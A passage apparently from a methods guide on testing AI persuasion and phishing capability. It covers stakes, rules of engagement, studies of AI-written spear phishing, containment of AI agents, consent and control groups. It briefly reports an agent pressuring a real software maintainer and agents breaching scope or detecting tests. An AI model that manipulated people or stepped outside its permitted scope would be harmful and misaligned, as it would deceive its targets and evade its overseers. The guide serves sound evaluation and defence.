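The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let participants choose again. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three groups whose chatbot promoted sponsored books, and by 3.2 points in the group whose chatbot only listed them first. The search group's drop of 1.2 points was not statistically significant. Most people who had kept their book the first time chose to keep it again.

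Nobody received a book, because the researchers discovered after collecting the data that they couldn't deliver the e-books. Instead, they paid the retail price to participants who had chosen to keep their book. This doesn't undermine the results, because participants had made their choices expecting a book. It could matter for later studies, though, if people learn that researchers don't always deliver what they offer.

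### Choosing a stake

Suppose a bank wants to know whether an AI could talk its customers into sending their savings to a stranger. Researchers can't put anyone's savings at risk, but they can choose the stake in steps:

1. Write down what yielding would cost the target in the situation that the claim is about, and what the persuader would gain. Here a customer might lose thousands of pounds, and the fraudster would gain them.
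2. Match the kind of stake even if the size is out of reach. Fraud takes money that people already have, so participants should have something to protect. Pay for a task they have just finished is better than a windfall that they can share.
3. Cap the loss. Participants should risk only the bonus, never their own money or the basic pay they agreed to. An ethics committee should review the amount, because a very large bonus may pressure people who are short of money to take part. If the team plans to refund losses, it should do so after the last decision, since a refund that participants expect removes the stake.
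4. Pilot the amount on people who have the neutral conversation. If all of them give the money away, or none would under any circumstances, the trial may have no room to detect a difference. Looking only at this group also stops the team from picking the amount that most favours the AI.
5. If the budget allows, assign two or more amounts at random and report the effect at each. This needs a large sample. Detecting a difference between the effects at two stakes takes about four times as many people as detecting an effect of the same size, so two amounts far apart are usually more useful than four close together.
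6. After the decision, ask participants whether they believed they would really lose the money. Then pay exactly as promised.
7. Give the persuader a reason to try. A human can earn more for succeeding, while an AI needs instructions at least as good as a fraudster would write. Publish the stakes on both sides, because a success rate means little without them.

If the largest acceptable stake is £20, the bank can learn how often an AI talks people out of £20 they have earned. It shouldn't multiply that rate by its number of customers to predict how many would lose their savings. It would need evidence from cases where people's savings were at risk, such as its own fraud records, to make that prediction.

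## Setting limits on what may be tried

A criminal who wants someone's savings can phone them at night, quote from stolen bank statements or threaten their family. No research team can allow all of that, so every trial measures a persuader working under limits. The limits protect people, but they also change the success rate, and some raise it.

### How security testers agree on limits

In a penetration test, a client pays testers to attack its systems, and sometimes to deceive its staff, so that it can fix weaknesses before criminals find them. Much of this work would be a crime without permission, so the testers and the client sign rules of engagement, a written agreement on whom the testers may approach, how and when they may do so, and when they must stop. SP 800-115, the testing guide of the US standards agency NIST, explains that these rules also authorise activities that the client's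 policies usually forbid.

PTES tells testers not to begin until the customer has signed a document that sets out the scope. The customer can give permission only for what it controls. If a bank rents its email system from another company, both guides say the testers should normally get that company's permission too.

The scope should list what is off-limits as well as what is allowed. NIST wants prohibited activities stated "in a way that leaves no room for interpretation". For a test of staff, PTES suggests asking the client for the email addresses and phone numbers that the testers may use. The client should also approve in writing every pretext, meaning the false story or identity that a tester uses. Some pretexts that work for criminals would be unacceptable in an office.

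The agreement also specifies where the testers will store the information they collect, how they will send it and when they will delete it. PTES recommends an emergency contact list that includes the testers and gives two ways to reach each person at any hour. NIST's template adds criteria for halting the test and a procedure for resuming it. For example, if the testers find a real intruder, they should leave the affected systems alone while the client responds.

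Both guides deal mainly with computers. NIST's section on social engineering is two paragraphs long, and PTES covers pretexts in one paragraph. A team that tests persuasion has to decide for itself how hard a tester may press someone who has already said no.

Banks in the euro area have newer rules under TIBER-EU, the European Central Bank's framework for tests in which a "red team" acts as a realistic attacker against a financial institution's live systems. EU law requires significant institutions to undergo such tests at least every three years, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025). In the current framework, the ECB (2025) says contracts should prohibit blackmail and threatening or bribing employees. A small group inside the bank, the control team, knows about the test and can halt it at any time.

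The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025) requires the testers' plan to list allowed and forbidden techniques, including the "ethical boundaries for social engineering", and to explain how the testers will protect people's privacy. The guidance doesn't define those boundaries, so each bank has to agree on them with its testers.

### A harmful pretext and an unclear authority

In December 2020, the web company GoDaddy tested its staff with a phishing email that announced a $650 holiday bonus and asked them to fill in their details to receive it. GoDaddy had already told workers that they would get no bonus that year, according to The Hill's *GoDaddy uses fake holiday bonus notification to test employees on email phishing* (2020). About 500 employees clicked, NDTV reported, and Business Insider wrote that the company invited employees who failed the test to retake its security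 training. GoDaddy apologised, saying that the test had mimicked real attacks but that the company needed to be more sensitive to its employees.

GoDaddy could have found out whether staff type their details into a strange form by writing to them about parking permits, although the message it used was realistic, since criminals do send ones like it. Written approval from the client wouldn't have helped, because the client itself chose to send the message. It would be better for someone outside the security team, such as a staff representative, to read each pretext and consider how an employee would feel on learning it was false.

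Testers themselves may suffer when their authority is unclear. In September 2019, police arrested Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn of the security firm Coalfire in the middle of the night inside the Dallas County Courthouse in Iowa. The state's court administration had hired Coalfire. SecureWorld (2019) published parts of the agreement, which provided for physical tests "during the day and evening" and allowed "limited physical bypass", but barred the testers from forcing doors open or subverting alarms. The court administration first said that it hadn't intended or anticipated forced entry into a building, and later that it and Coalfire had interpreted the agreement differently.

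The two testers say in *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026) that the state had specifically asked for covert entry after hours, and that six officers checked their authorisation and told them they were free to go. Then the sheriff arrived and had them jailed. He insisted that he controlled the courthouse and that only he could authorise such work, according to Reason's *Brickbat* (2026). The felony charges were reduced to misdemeanours and eventually dropped. In January 2026, the county and the sheriff agreed to pay the two men $600,000, according to their lawyer's announcement, *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* (Diaz, 2026).

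NIST's template recommends giving testers a signed form to show to the police. By the testers' account, their papers satisfied everyone except the county sheriff. The state had authorised them to enter the building, but the sheriff regarded it as his and thought they needed his permission too. The phrase "limited physical bypass" was also unclear about which doors they could open and how. A similar dispute could arise in an AI trial if a company agrees to a test that also reaches a supplier's staff. Either the supplier should sign as well, or the AI should have no way of contacting the supplier's staff.

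### Whether to test people at work at all

Some security professionals would not target people in penetration tests at all. In *Don't include social engineering in penetration tests*, the software developer Jacob Kaplan-Moss (2017) argued that social engineering tests do harm and teach very little. People who fall for one tend to feel terrible, and their employers often make it worse. He had seen employees formally reprimanded, stripped of access privileges and, in one case, told off in front of the whole company.

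He had also seen some testers threaten support staff when gentler methods failed. One broke an engineer's car window to take a laptop, and another followed an employee home about six times, until she thought she had a stalker and called the police. In his experience, at least half of the tests that included social engineering involved borderline or inappropriate conduct. He accepted that his sample might be biased, but thought even 5 or 10% would be too much.

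He thought the findings didn't justify any of this. Every organisation can be phished, so a company learns nothing new when an employee clicks. The usual response is more training, which he thought didn't work. He proposed a simulation instead. One employee secretly agrees to hand over their password, and the testers carry on as if they had stolen it. The security team might get 24 hours to notice before the employee reports the theft. Nobody is tricked, and the company finds out whether it can detect an intruder and limit the damage.

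The misconduct he describes is a good argument for stricter limits, but it doesn't show that a well-run test is impossible. A TIBER-EU contract, for instance, would forbid the threats. Archibald and Renaud (2019) argue that testing lets an impartial investigator find weaknesses before somebody malicious does. *How to Integrate Social Engineering into an Information Security Assessment* warns that testers easily go too far, but argues that a company that leaves social engineering out of its assessment is ignoring a threat that may dramatically affect its risk.

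Kaplan-Moss is right that a company learns nothing new when one employee clicks. The best reply is that a test can show things the company may not know, such as whether its help desk follows the rule about calling people back before resetting a password, and whether that rule stops anyone. NIST asks testers to report the tactics that failed as well as those that worked, and the failed tactics show which procedures were effective. A simulated theft can't show this, because it starts after the employee has given in. NIST also says that the results should be used to improve the organisation's security, not to single out individuals. An employer that intends to discipline people who fail should take Kaplan-Moss's advice.

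A trial of AI persuasion has to include the persuasion, so his simulation can't replace it. His worry about harm still applies, perhaps more strongly, because the benefit goes mainly to researchers or an AI company rather than to the employees. That is a reason to use volunteers where the research question allows it, and to give the employer only group totals.

### How each limit biases the result

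Limits on the persuader usually make a trial's success rate too low, and limits on the target usually make it too high. The rate is a lower bound for a real attacker who would do at least as well outside the trial, and an upper bound for one who would do no better. Either bound holds only if the real targets and the attacker's skill are similar to those in the trial.

| Rule of the trial | What could happen outside it | The trial's rate is |
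|---|---|---|
| No bribes or threats | The attacker offers money or frightens the target | A lower bound |
| Approved pretexts only | The attacker tells any story that works | A lower bound |
| No private data | The attacker uses stolen records | A lower bound |
| The persuader keeps to one channel | The attacker follows an email with a phone call | A lower bound |
| The target must keep talking | The target hangs up | An upper bound |
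| The target can't check the story | The target rings the bank | An upper bound |
| Email filters let the test messages through | The filters stop some of them | An upper bound |
| A short session binds both sides | The attacker comes back, or the target sleeps on it | Neither |

Each row holds only if the other rules make no difference. Threats can also backfire by leading the target to go to the police. A success rate measured under a ban on threats is therefore a lower bound for a fraudster who knows when to use them, but it may overstate the success of one who threatens everybody.

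Withholding private data from the AI can make a trial greatly understate the threat. In the field study by Czybik and colleagues, people clicked on personalised messages more than twice as often as on generic ones. Giving the AI a detailed profile of each target can make a trial overstate the threat, since an ordinary criminal may not have one. Under a sensible rule in the ECB's TIBER-EU framework, any information the bank supplies should be something an advanced attacker could have obtained with more time and no moral or legal constraints.

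Restricting a trial to one channel often restricts both the AI and the target. If the AI can't phone the target, the measured success rate is too low, but if the target can't phone anyone either, it may be too high. An employee who gets an odd request can ask a colleague, but a volunteer in a chat window usually has nobody to ask. Researchers who want a lower bound on the real success rate should let volunteers look things up and make calls.

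Time limits have the same effect. NIST points out that testers, unlike attackers, often have to work within set hours or dates. TIBER-EU allows at least 12 weeks for active testing, whereas the fundraising conversations in the Save the Children experiment typically lasted about ten minutes. Over the extra weeks, a fraudster could build trust, but the target could also have second thoughts.

The AI-box game has the clearest rule in the attacker's favour, since its lone gatekeeper has to keep talking for at least two hours. Paid volunteers face a milder form of the same pressure if they must finish the conversation to be paid. Office tests can favour the attacker less visibly. For example, NIST allows administrators to set their monitoring systems to ignore traffic from the testers' machines. If a bank does this with its email filters, the results measure how staff respond to the messages they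 see, not the share of attacks that would get through.

Authorised testers also have less to fear than real attackers. De Mercurio and Wynn say they stayed in the courthouse and carried on testing after the alarm went off. A burglar would presumably have left, so anything the two testers got into after that is weak evidence of what a burglar would reach.

Most trials combine rules of both kinds, so their success rates are neither upper nor lower bounds. To get a lower bound, a team can keep the bans that protect people but let targets walk away, check the story and ask for advice. It should also allow for chance by using the low end of the interval. In the invented phishing test from earlier, 9% of employees entered a password, but the interval began at 6%, which is roughly the defensible lower bound.

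Strict limits therefore do little to weaken a finding of a high success rate, since a less restricted attacker would probably do even better. They matter much more when the persuader fails. A success rate of zero under strict limits is poor evidence that a model is safe, because it gives only a lower bound of zero, which was already known without a trial.

### Help for testers who get stuck

TIBER-EU partly makes up for the testers' limits with what it calls leg-ups. If the testers run out of time or the bank's defences hold, the bank can give them access or information so they can go on to the next stage. The control team and the test manager, who works for the supervising authority, must both approve each leg-up, and it must be logged. The ECB asks testers to plan likely leg-ups beforehand, stating who will grant each one and by when. The bank shouldn't switch off its security controls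 or hand over the final objective as a leg-up.

The log matters because help changes what the result means. Suppose testers make 20 attempts to get into a bank's payment system through its staff. In 4 attempts they talk an employee out of a password, and in the other 16 the bank gives them a working account. They reach the payment system in 15 attempts. That 75% success rate describes an attacker who already has an account. If 3 of the 15 successes began with a password the testers obtained themselves, the unaided rate was 3 in 20, or 15%.

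A researcher who rewrites an AI's instructions halfway through a conversation, or restarts it after a mistake, is also helping it. The trial can allow this, but the report should give the results with and without help.

### When the persuader is an AI agent

An AI agent is a model that can use tools, for example to send email, browse the web or run code. In a plain chat trial, the model can reach only the person in the conversation, but an agent with an email account can also write to that person's manager or to a stranger.

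Human testers who sign rules of engagement know that they could lose their jobs or be prosecuted for breaking them. An instruction in a prompt carries no such penalties, and the model may misinterpret it, lose track of it during a long task, or break it because doing so helps complete the task. An agent put pressure on a real software maintainer during UK AI Security Institute tests in July 2026.

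A breach that is rare in a single run becomes likely over a whole trial. If an agent goes out of scope in 1% of runs, the chance of at least one breach in 250 independent runs is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 92%. An agent can also send hundreds of messages before anyone reads the first one.

The team should therefore write the limits in the prompt and also enforce them technically. It can set the mail server to deliver only to approved addresses and the browser to open only approved sites. The agent should have no payment card, no passwords beyond those it needs, and no permission to change the server's settings or its own logs. Someone should be able to stop every run at once. Before the trial, a researcher should check that the mail block works by trying to send a message to an unapproved address.

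TIBER-EU lets human testers depart from their planned techniques when they need to. An agent can have similar freedom, but only within limits it can't change. It should also be able to stop and ask a researcher when it is unsure about the scope, just as NIST tells testers to talk to the client's contact person.

If the server blocks an email to an employee's husband, nobody is harmed, but the agent still tried to contact someone who had never agreed to take part. The team should report that attempt as a result of the trial, separately from the success rate. Nobody can know whether the blocked email would have worked. The agent may also have inferred from the error message that it was in a test, so the team should interpret its later behaviour in that run with care. If the agent obtains a password by breaking the rules, the team shouldn't count it as a success or drop the run without saying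 so.

For each test, NIST recommends recording the time, the tool, the commands and the address of the machine that the testers used. With an agent, the team should also record the full text of every message and every blocked action, and keep all these records where the agent can't edit them.

### Specimen rules of engagement

These rules are for an invented trial at a bank. Each volunteer receives a dummy account containing a £20 bonus, and an AI agent tries to get the password.

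| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Authority | The bank's head of security, the bank's lawyers, the company that hosts its email and the researchers' ethics committee all sign before the trial starts. |
| Targets | The agent may contact only the 200 employees in Annex A, who have agreed to take part. Their colleagues, customers and families are out of scope. |
| Channel and time | The agent may email work addresses between 9 am and 5 pm on weekdays, for four weeks, with at most three messages per person per day. |
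| Pretexts | The agent may use only the six stories in Annex B, which a staff representative has read. None concerns pay, dismissal, health or family. |
| Forbidden | The agent may not threaten anyone, offer money, ask for a real password or pose as a named colleague. |
| Information | The agent receives each person's name and job title, and no private data. |
| Targets' freedom | Employees may ignore, report or check any message. The bank's email filters stay on. |
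| Success | An employee enters the dummy password on the test page and loses the £20. The page checks the entry without storing it. |
| Technical limits | The mail server delivers only to Annex A. The agent has no other internet access and can't alter the server or the logs. |
| Help | Researchers give the agent no help during a run. They log every restart and the reason for it. |
| Stopping | Any employee can withdraw by phoning the duty researcher, who is available at all hours. The researcher ends a run at the first blocked attempt to go out of scope. All runs stop if a message gets past the block, an employee is distressed or the bank comes under real attack. Only the signatories can restart them. |
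| Records | Researchers keep every message and tool call, and report out-of-scope attempts next to the success rate. The bank sees group totals only. Researchers delete all names after 90 days. |
| Bias | These limits restrict the agent and leave employees free to protect themselves. The rate is a lower bound for a similarly skilled attacker who wants the same £20 from similar people. It isn't an estimate for their savings. |

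## Choosing human targets

All 200 bank employees in the specimen rules had agreed to take part. Colleagues who declined might have been warier or easier to fool, and the trial results can't be used to tell which. A success rate applies to particular people with particular knowledge, so a report should state who the targets were, how the researchers found them and what the researchers told them.

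### Who takes part

Survey platforms such as Prolific and Amazon's MTurk pay people small sums to do tasks online. A team can recruit thousands of people there in days and assign each one at random. The participants rarely know each other, so they can't warn each other. This makes the platforms good places to compare persuaders.

Platforms are worse for estimating how often ordinary people would be deceived. *Careless Participants Are Essential for Our Phishing Study* (2021) tested 300 workers from each of these two platforms and found that the two groups had significantly different characteristics. Screening workers for attention also introduced a demographic bias. Survey researchers often drop inattentive people to get cleaner data, but people who skim a survey may also skim a fraudster's email, so a phishing trial that drops them may lose some of the most likely victims.

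A workplace test reaches people who would never sign up for a study. Baillon, de Bruin and colleagues (2019), in *Informing, simulating experience, or both*, tested 10,929 of the 12,567 employees of the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs. Most exclusions were for technical reasons, but the team also left out some people because of their rank, including the minister and the secretary-general. The test therefore provides no evidence about the high-stakes decision-makers who concern the drafters of the EU's Code. The click rate among the ministry's staff in 2015 is a reasonable first guess for similar offices, but not for a hospital or for pensioners at home.

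Colleagues also talk to each other, so one group's treatment can affect another. To prevent this, Baillon and colleagues assigned whole units of about 60 people instead of individuals. Even so, after the first fake email, somebody posted an online notice in one division that exposed it, and people who weren't supposed to know could read the notice. The team reported its results both with and without that division. In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), a year-long workplace test, researchers randomly split employees into 30 groups, partly to reduce the chance that people in the same department would warn each other.

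Assigning whole units makes the estimate less precise than assigning the same number of people separately, because people who work together tend to behave alike. To account for this, statisticians divide the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of people per unit and *ρ* is the correlation between two members of the same unit. With 60 people per unit and an assumed correlation of 0.02, the divisor is 2.18. The ministry's 10,929 employees would then provide about as much information as 5,000 people assigned separately.

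Yudkowsky's policy was to play only against convinced sceptics. They are the right targets for testing the claim that a determined person can always refuse, but their results can't be used to estimate the success rate among the public, AI researchers or even other sceptics, most of whom never asked to play.

People can also be confident without being resistant. In *Engineered Persuasion*, 93% of participants were very or somewhat confident that they could detect phishing, so admitting only confident people would have excluded just 7% of them. A team that wants resistant targets should select people by what they have done, for example by choosing staff who reported the last three test emails. If the claim is about people guarding an AI, the best targets would be people with the training and supervision that real guards would have.

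### What the targets know

A target may know nothing about a test, know that one is coming but not when, or know that every message is fake. In *Phishing in Organizations*, the employees didn't know about the study but knew that their company might occasionally send phishing exercises.

In *Phishing for the Truth*, 117 people role-played managing 50 emails, and only half were told that the study was about phishing. The informed half handled the phishing emails significantly better and took longer to decide. They were better at telling phishing from real email, not just more suspicious of everything. Telling participants what a test is about can therefore make them look more skilled than they are in daily life, and counting the genuine emails they reject won't reveal the problem. Both groups knew they were in a study and handling someone else's inbox, so the experiment probably doesn't capture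 the whole gap between a laboratory and real life.

Baillon and colleagues measured how warnings changed ministry employees' responses to a fake email in their own inboxes. In the control group, about a third clicked on the email and 22% gave a password. Three emails about phishing in the preceding weeks cut clicks by 7 percentage points and passwords by 6. An earlier fake email, which the ministry exposed the same day, cut clicks by 9 points and passwords by 8. Combining the two did little better than the fake email alone. None of the employees knew they were in an experiment, so the results measure the effect of a warning, which isn't quite the same as the effect of knowing that researchers are watching.

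*Phishing in an Academic Community* speculates, to the contrary, that not knowing about the study made no significant difference to the students, since many people are aware of phishing anyway. The study didn't test this, and the role-play experiment is evidence against it. In *Falling for Phishing* (2021), the researchers told participants the topic from the start and expected them to be much more vigilant than usual. They accepted this because they wanted to ask people how they decided what to do with an email, which is hard while keeping the purpose secret.

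The click rate from a disclosed test isn't necessarily a lower bound, because some people may click knowing that the link is harmless. Czybik and colleagues told staff not to click on suspicious emails even if they thought the emails were part of the exercise. People who recognize a test may also enter bogus passwords. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), employees weren't told about the test, and the researchers didn't record what they typed into the fake login page. This protected the employees' passwords, but it also meant that the researchers couldn't tell real passwords from bogus ones.

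Researchers can also tell people they are in a study but hide its purpose. In *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018), the researchers worried that telling people to examine emails one by one would change how they behaved. So they presented a second study as unrelated to security, later sent participants a phishing email, and tracked clicks for 20 days.

### Three studies of personalised phishing

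Spear phishing is phishing tailored to its recipient. Three studies of AI-written spear phishing show how much the choice of targets matters.

Heiding and colleagues recruited 101 people through flyers on and around university campuses and through university mailing lists, and offered each a $5 gift card or donation. People who signed up gave their affiliation and field of work. The researchers told them to expect "targeted marketing emails", but didn't mention phishing or say that they would track clicks. They then assigned each person at random to one of four kinds of email:

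| Email | People who clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Control, adapted from ordinary spam | 3 of 26 | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 13 of 24 | 54% |
| Written by AI | 14 of 26 | 54% |
| Written by AI with human help | 14 of 25 | 56% |

The counts follow from the percentages in the 2024 version, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, although another passage there swaps the sizes of the two AI groups. One more click would change any of these rates by about 4 points. The researchers planned a sample large enough to detect a large effect, such as the gap between 12% and 54%, but it was far too small to establish that the AI and the experts were equally good.

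These volunteers had agreed to receive emails from strangers about their interests, so an invitation to join a research project may have looked like what they had signed up for. That probably raised the click rates. But only 60 of the 101 volunteers showed any activity after signing up. Some of the other 41 may never have seen the email, which would have lowered the rates. Dividing the clicks by 60 wouldn't correct for this, because clicking was one of the two ways to count as active.

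The control email also advertised a workshop costing $320, whereas the experts' email offered research assistant positions, so the offer, rather than the writing, may explain some of the difference between 12% and 54%. In 11 of the 24 copies of the experts' email, the link accidentally extended over the rest of the message. Eight of those 11 people clicked, compared with 5 of the other 13. With so few people, this difference could be due to chance, but it makes the experts' 54% an unreliable benchmark.

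For the 2026 survey in *Engineered Persuasion*, researchers recruited 180 employed US adults on Prolific, told them they would see simulated phishing messages and obtained their consent. Participants supplied their job title and duties, a coworker's first name and a shared project. OpenAI's GPT-4o then wrote each of them eight messages at four levels of detail. Each extra level raised the average rating of how convincing a message was by 2.4 points out of 100. It also raised the odds of participants saying they would click by 28%, so those odds roughly doubled from the least to the most detailed messages.

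The researchers state that they didn't design the survey to estimate how often phishing would succeed in practice. Participants saw no genuine emails, and they had to open the link, investigate, delete or report each message and couldn't ignore it. But the survey could test details that would be hard to justify in a secret test, because that would have meant sending deceptive emails naming real colleagues to real workplaces. It also produced explanations, namely that details matching people's work made a message more believable and that wrong or vague details gave it away.

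The largest of the three studies, by Czybik and colleagues for the USENIX Security Symposium of August 2026, tested 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany. The AI's personalised emails had a click rate of 10.0%. A senior phishing researcher also wrote 100 emails by hand, spending about seven minutes on each person, and 24% of these got a click. The AI therefore did worse than the expert, whereas in the earlier study it had appeared to match experts. But Heiding's experts had written one email for their whole group, while the Braunschweig researcher tailored each message. The studies also used different AI models. The Braunschweig team ran small open models on its own hardware, and Heiding's team used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Neither study tested anything close to the best models of 2026.

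The employees in Braunschweig hadn't volunteered, had regular phishing training and had received a warning a week before the first message, so the fall from 54% to 10% doesn't mean that AI phishing has become less effective. The researchers call their rates a lower bound because of these conditions, citing the Dutch experiment. If the warning cut clicks by about a fifth, as the information emails did in the ministry, the rate without it would have been about 13%.

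Selection also affects the paper's main finding, that personalisation almost tripled the click rate. The team could personalise emails only for the 4,010 employees it had found public information about. The other 3,731 all got generic emails and clicked less. Among employees with public information, about 7% clicked on the AI's generic email and about 10% on its personalised ones, an increase of about half, averaging over the paper's three subgroups. This comparison is fairer because either email could have gone to the same people, but the 7% is imprecise because only about 300 of these employees got the AI's generic email. A human-written generic email did worse, at about 5%.

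### How hard the message was to spot

A firm can lower the click rate in its phishing tests by sending an email that is easier to spot. NIST researchers published the Phish Scale in 2020 so that organisations could account for this. It rates how hard a particular message is for particular people to recognise as phishing.

The rater first counts the cues that could give the message away, such as spelling mistakes, an odd sender address, a generic greeting or a threat. Messages with fewer cues are harder to spot. One to eight cues count as few, nine to fourteen as some, and fifteen or more as many.

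The rater then scores premise alignment, NIST's term for how well the story fits the recipients' work. The rater gives each of five elements 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8 points, adds the first four and subtracts the fifth, which covers training or warnings about that kind of message. A total of 10 or less is low, 11 to 17 is medium, and 18 or more is high.

The invoice email from the invented firm can serve as an example. Suppose it greets each employee by name and carries a full signature. It says that an invoice is two weeks overdue and asks the reader to open it today to avoid a late fee. A rater might find six cues: an outside sender address, a link that hides its destination, no company logo, a deadline, a threatened fee and the imitation of a business process. That counts as few. The fit depends on who receives it:

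| Element | Accounts staff | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Imitates a workplace process | 8 | 2 |
| Is relevant to their work | 8 | 0 |
| Fits other current events | 2 | 0 |
| Makes them worry about not clicking | 4 | 2 |
| Training or warnings (subtracted) | −2 | −2 |
| Total | 20 (high) | 2 (low) |

Finally, the rater combines the two judgements. The email has few cues, so it is very difficult for the accounts staff, for whom the fit is high, and moderately difficult for the engineers, for whom it is low. If the accounts staff had just had a course on fake invoices, the rater might subtract 8 instead of 2. Their total would then be 14, a medium fit, but the email would still count as very difficult because the categories are broad.

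In the invented test, 44 of 200 employees (22%) clicked. Suppose that 24 of the 40 accounts staff clicked (60%) and 20 of the 160 engineers did (12.5%). A firm with the same click rate in each group but only 10 accounts staff would have an overall rate of about 15%, and might wrongly conclude that its people were more careful.

Real click rates vary just as widely within one organisation. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, tested about 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a hospital system in California, with ten different lures. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about updating an Outlook password, while about 31% clicked on one about a change to the holiday policy. A team that tested only one of these messages could report either figure as the staff's susceptibility to phishing. Click rates vary less between similar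 messages. In Braunschweig, three password emails had click rates of 4.1%, 5.3% and 7.0%, although they imitated different services and went to different groups of staff.

Whether to hold message difficulty constant depends on the claim being tested. A firm that compares this year's staff with last year's should use equally difficult messages. A trial that compares an AI with a human writer shouldn't adjust for difficulty afterwards, because writing a message that is hard to recognise is part of the skill being compared. The trial should give both writers the same information and task, then have someone who doesn't know who wrote each message rate the difficulty of a sample before seeing the click results. These ratings can help explain a difference, but they are judgements and two raters may disagree. The scale also wasn't made for conversations, in which a persuader can change its story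 after each reply.

### Consent, deception and debriefing

Ethics committees normally expect people to know what they are agreeing to, and a secret phishing test can't meet that standard. US federal rules allow a committee to waive or alter consent if the risk is minimal, the study couldn't practicably go ahead otherwise, and participants' rights and welfare don't suffer. Where appropriate, participants must get the missing information afterwards. Researchers have used quite different arrangements:

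| Study | What targets knew beforehand | Consent and debriefing |
|---|---|---|
| *Engineered Persuasion* | The messages were simulated phishing | Full consent at the start |
| Heiding and colleagues | "Targeted marketing emails" would arrive | Consent to that description, then a full debriefing |
| *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* | A study with another stated purpose | Debriefing and consent afterwards, with a right to withdraw data |
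| *Content, Nudges and Incentives* | Nothing about the test | Debriefing by email, with an opt-out |
| Baillon and colleagues | Nothing about the experiment | Employees' council informed, staff debriefed the next day |
| Czybik and colleagues | A phishing exercise was coming | No individual consent or opt-out, debriefing a week after the last email |

Neither Czybik's institute nor the university it tested has an American-style ethics board, so the researchers got approval from data protection officers and the university's administration. They ran the study within mandatory training that the elected staff council had approved. They argued that the study added little risk because the university would have sent generic phishing emails anyway. Before sending the personalised emails, they read every one and removed four.

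The argument works well for the generic emails but less well for the personalised ones, because the usual training didn't involve searching the web for each employee and having an AI write a profile of them. The team limited the harm by keeping the data on its own servers, promising to delete it when the study ended and never linking clicks to names. But a staff council's approval isn't the same as consent from each employee, especially when employees can't opt out.

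A compromise is to ask people to agree to deception without telling them when it will come. The bank could tell its volunteers that in the next three months they may get messages meant to mislead them. They would know the risks and could refuse, but wouldn't be expecting any particular email. The trial would still miss everyone who declined, and the volunteers might be unusually alert at first. If the bank randomly varies how long it waits before sending the messages, it can see whether people become easier to fool as the weeks pass.

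The debriefing should explain what was false, why the researchers hid it, what they recorded and whom to contact. If an AI made false claims about health or politics, the debriefing should correct each one, since people may otherwise go on believing them. Debriefing people early may tip off colleagues who haven't had their message yet, but waiting leaves people deceived for longer. Researchers can reduce both problems by sending every message within a short period.

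People also need a real chance to withdraw their data, and withdrawals can bias the result. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, 14 people opted out after the debriefing, and the researchers excluded them. Suppose 10 people withdraw from the invented test of 200, in which 18 had entered a password. If all 10 were among those 18, the remaining data would show 8 successes in 190, or about 4%, instead of 9%. The firm can't check the withdrawn records, but it can publish the number of withdrawals and the range of possible results, which here is 8 to 18 successes in 200.

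## Choosing the comparison

Some people would do what a persuader wants even if nobody tried to persuade them. A success rate includes these people, so a trial must also measure what happens without the persuader, or with a different one.

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, gave 888 Americans a ten-question quiz with two possible answers to each question. Some took it alone. Others chatted with a persuader, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. People who took the quiz alone got 70% of the questions right and 30% wrong. When Claude argued for the right answer, people got 82% right, and when it argued for the wrong answer, they got 45% wrong. Claude therefore added about 12 points to the right answers and 15 to the wrong ones.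 The first effect was smaller partly because scores had less room to rise from 70% than to fall. Without the group that took the quiz alone, comparing 82% with 45% would make Claude look much more persuasive when it told the truth.

Different comparisons answer different questions:

| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| No contact | How much does an encounter with the persuader change, for whatever reason? |
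| Static message | Does a conversation achieve more than a leaflet? |
| Active control | How much of the change comes from the attempt to persuade? |
| Ordinary person | Does the AI do better than someone without special skill? |
| Expert | Does the AI do better than the people a campaign could already hire? |
| The same AI under a constraint | Which feature of the AI produces its effect? |

An AI can easily beat no contact and still add little to what a campaign already does. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues) found that reading a 200-word message by GPT-4.5 moved people's political opinions by 6.9 points on a 100-point scale. A conversation with the same model moved them by 10.5 points, or 3.6 more. A campaign that already sends out leaflets should count only the 3.6 points as its gain. Even that gain applies only to people who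 have the conversation, and the UK AI Security Institute's *How do AI models persuade?* cautions that it is unclear how far people would choose to do so outside a survey.

### What an active control removes

In Liu and colleagues' quiz, people working alone could move on after 20 seconds, while those with a partner had to spend at least two minutes on each question. The extra time alone might have changed some answers. It can't explain the main result, because extra thinking would be unlikely to make people more accurate when Claude was truthful and less accurate when it lied. But in a trial that pushes everyone in one direction, a time difference like this could be mistaken for persuasion.

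An active control group has a similar conversation without the persuasion. In the experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, the control group talked to an AI about a neutral, non-political topic and rated the same policy as the other participants, before and after the conversation. Any change caused by answering the question twice, or by chatting for several minutes, should therefore appear in both groups. The control topic must be unrelated to the outcome. A chat about hospital waiting lists would be a poor control for a trial about health spending.

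An active control still leaves some unwanted differences between the groups. Someone who has just heard ten minutes of argument for a policy can guess which answer the researchers hope for, while someone who has chatted about a neutral topic can't. A human persuader also differs from an AI control both in being human and in trying to persuade.

That second problem doesn't affect a direct comparison between an AI and a human. Professional canvassers moved attitudes by 6.9 points more than the control conversation did, and the AI moved them by about 12.8. If a better control had lowered both figures by 2 points, the AI's lead would still be 5.9 points, but the ratio of the two effects would rise from about 1.9 to 2.2. A lead in points is therefore safer to report than a claim that the AI is "twice as persuasive".

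### Five kinds of human persuader

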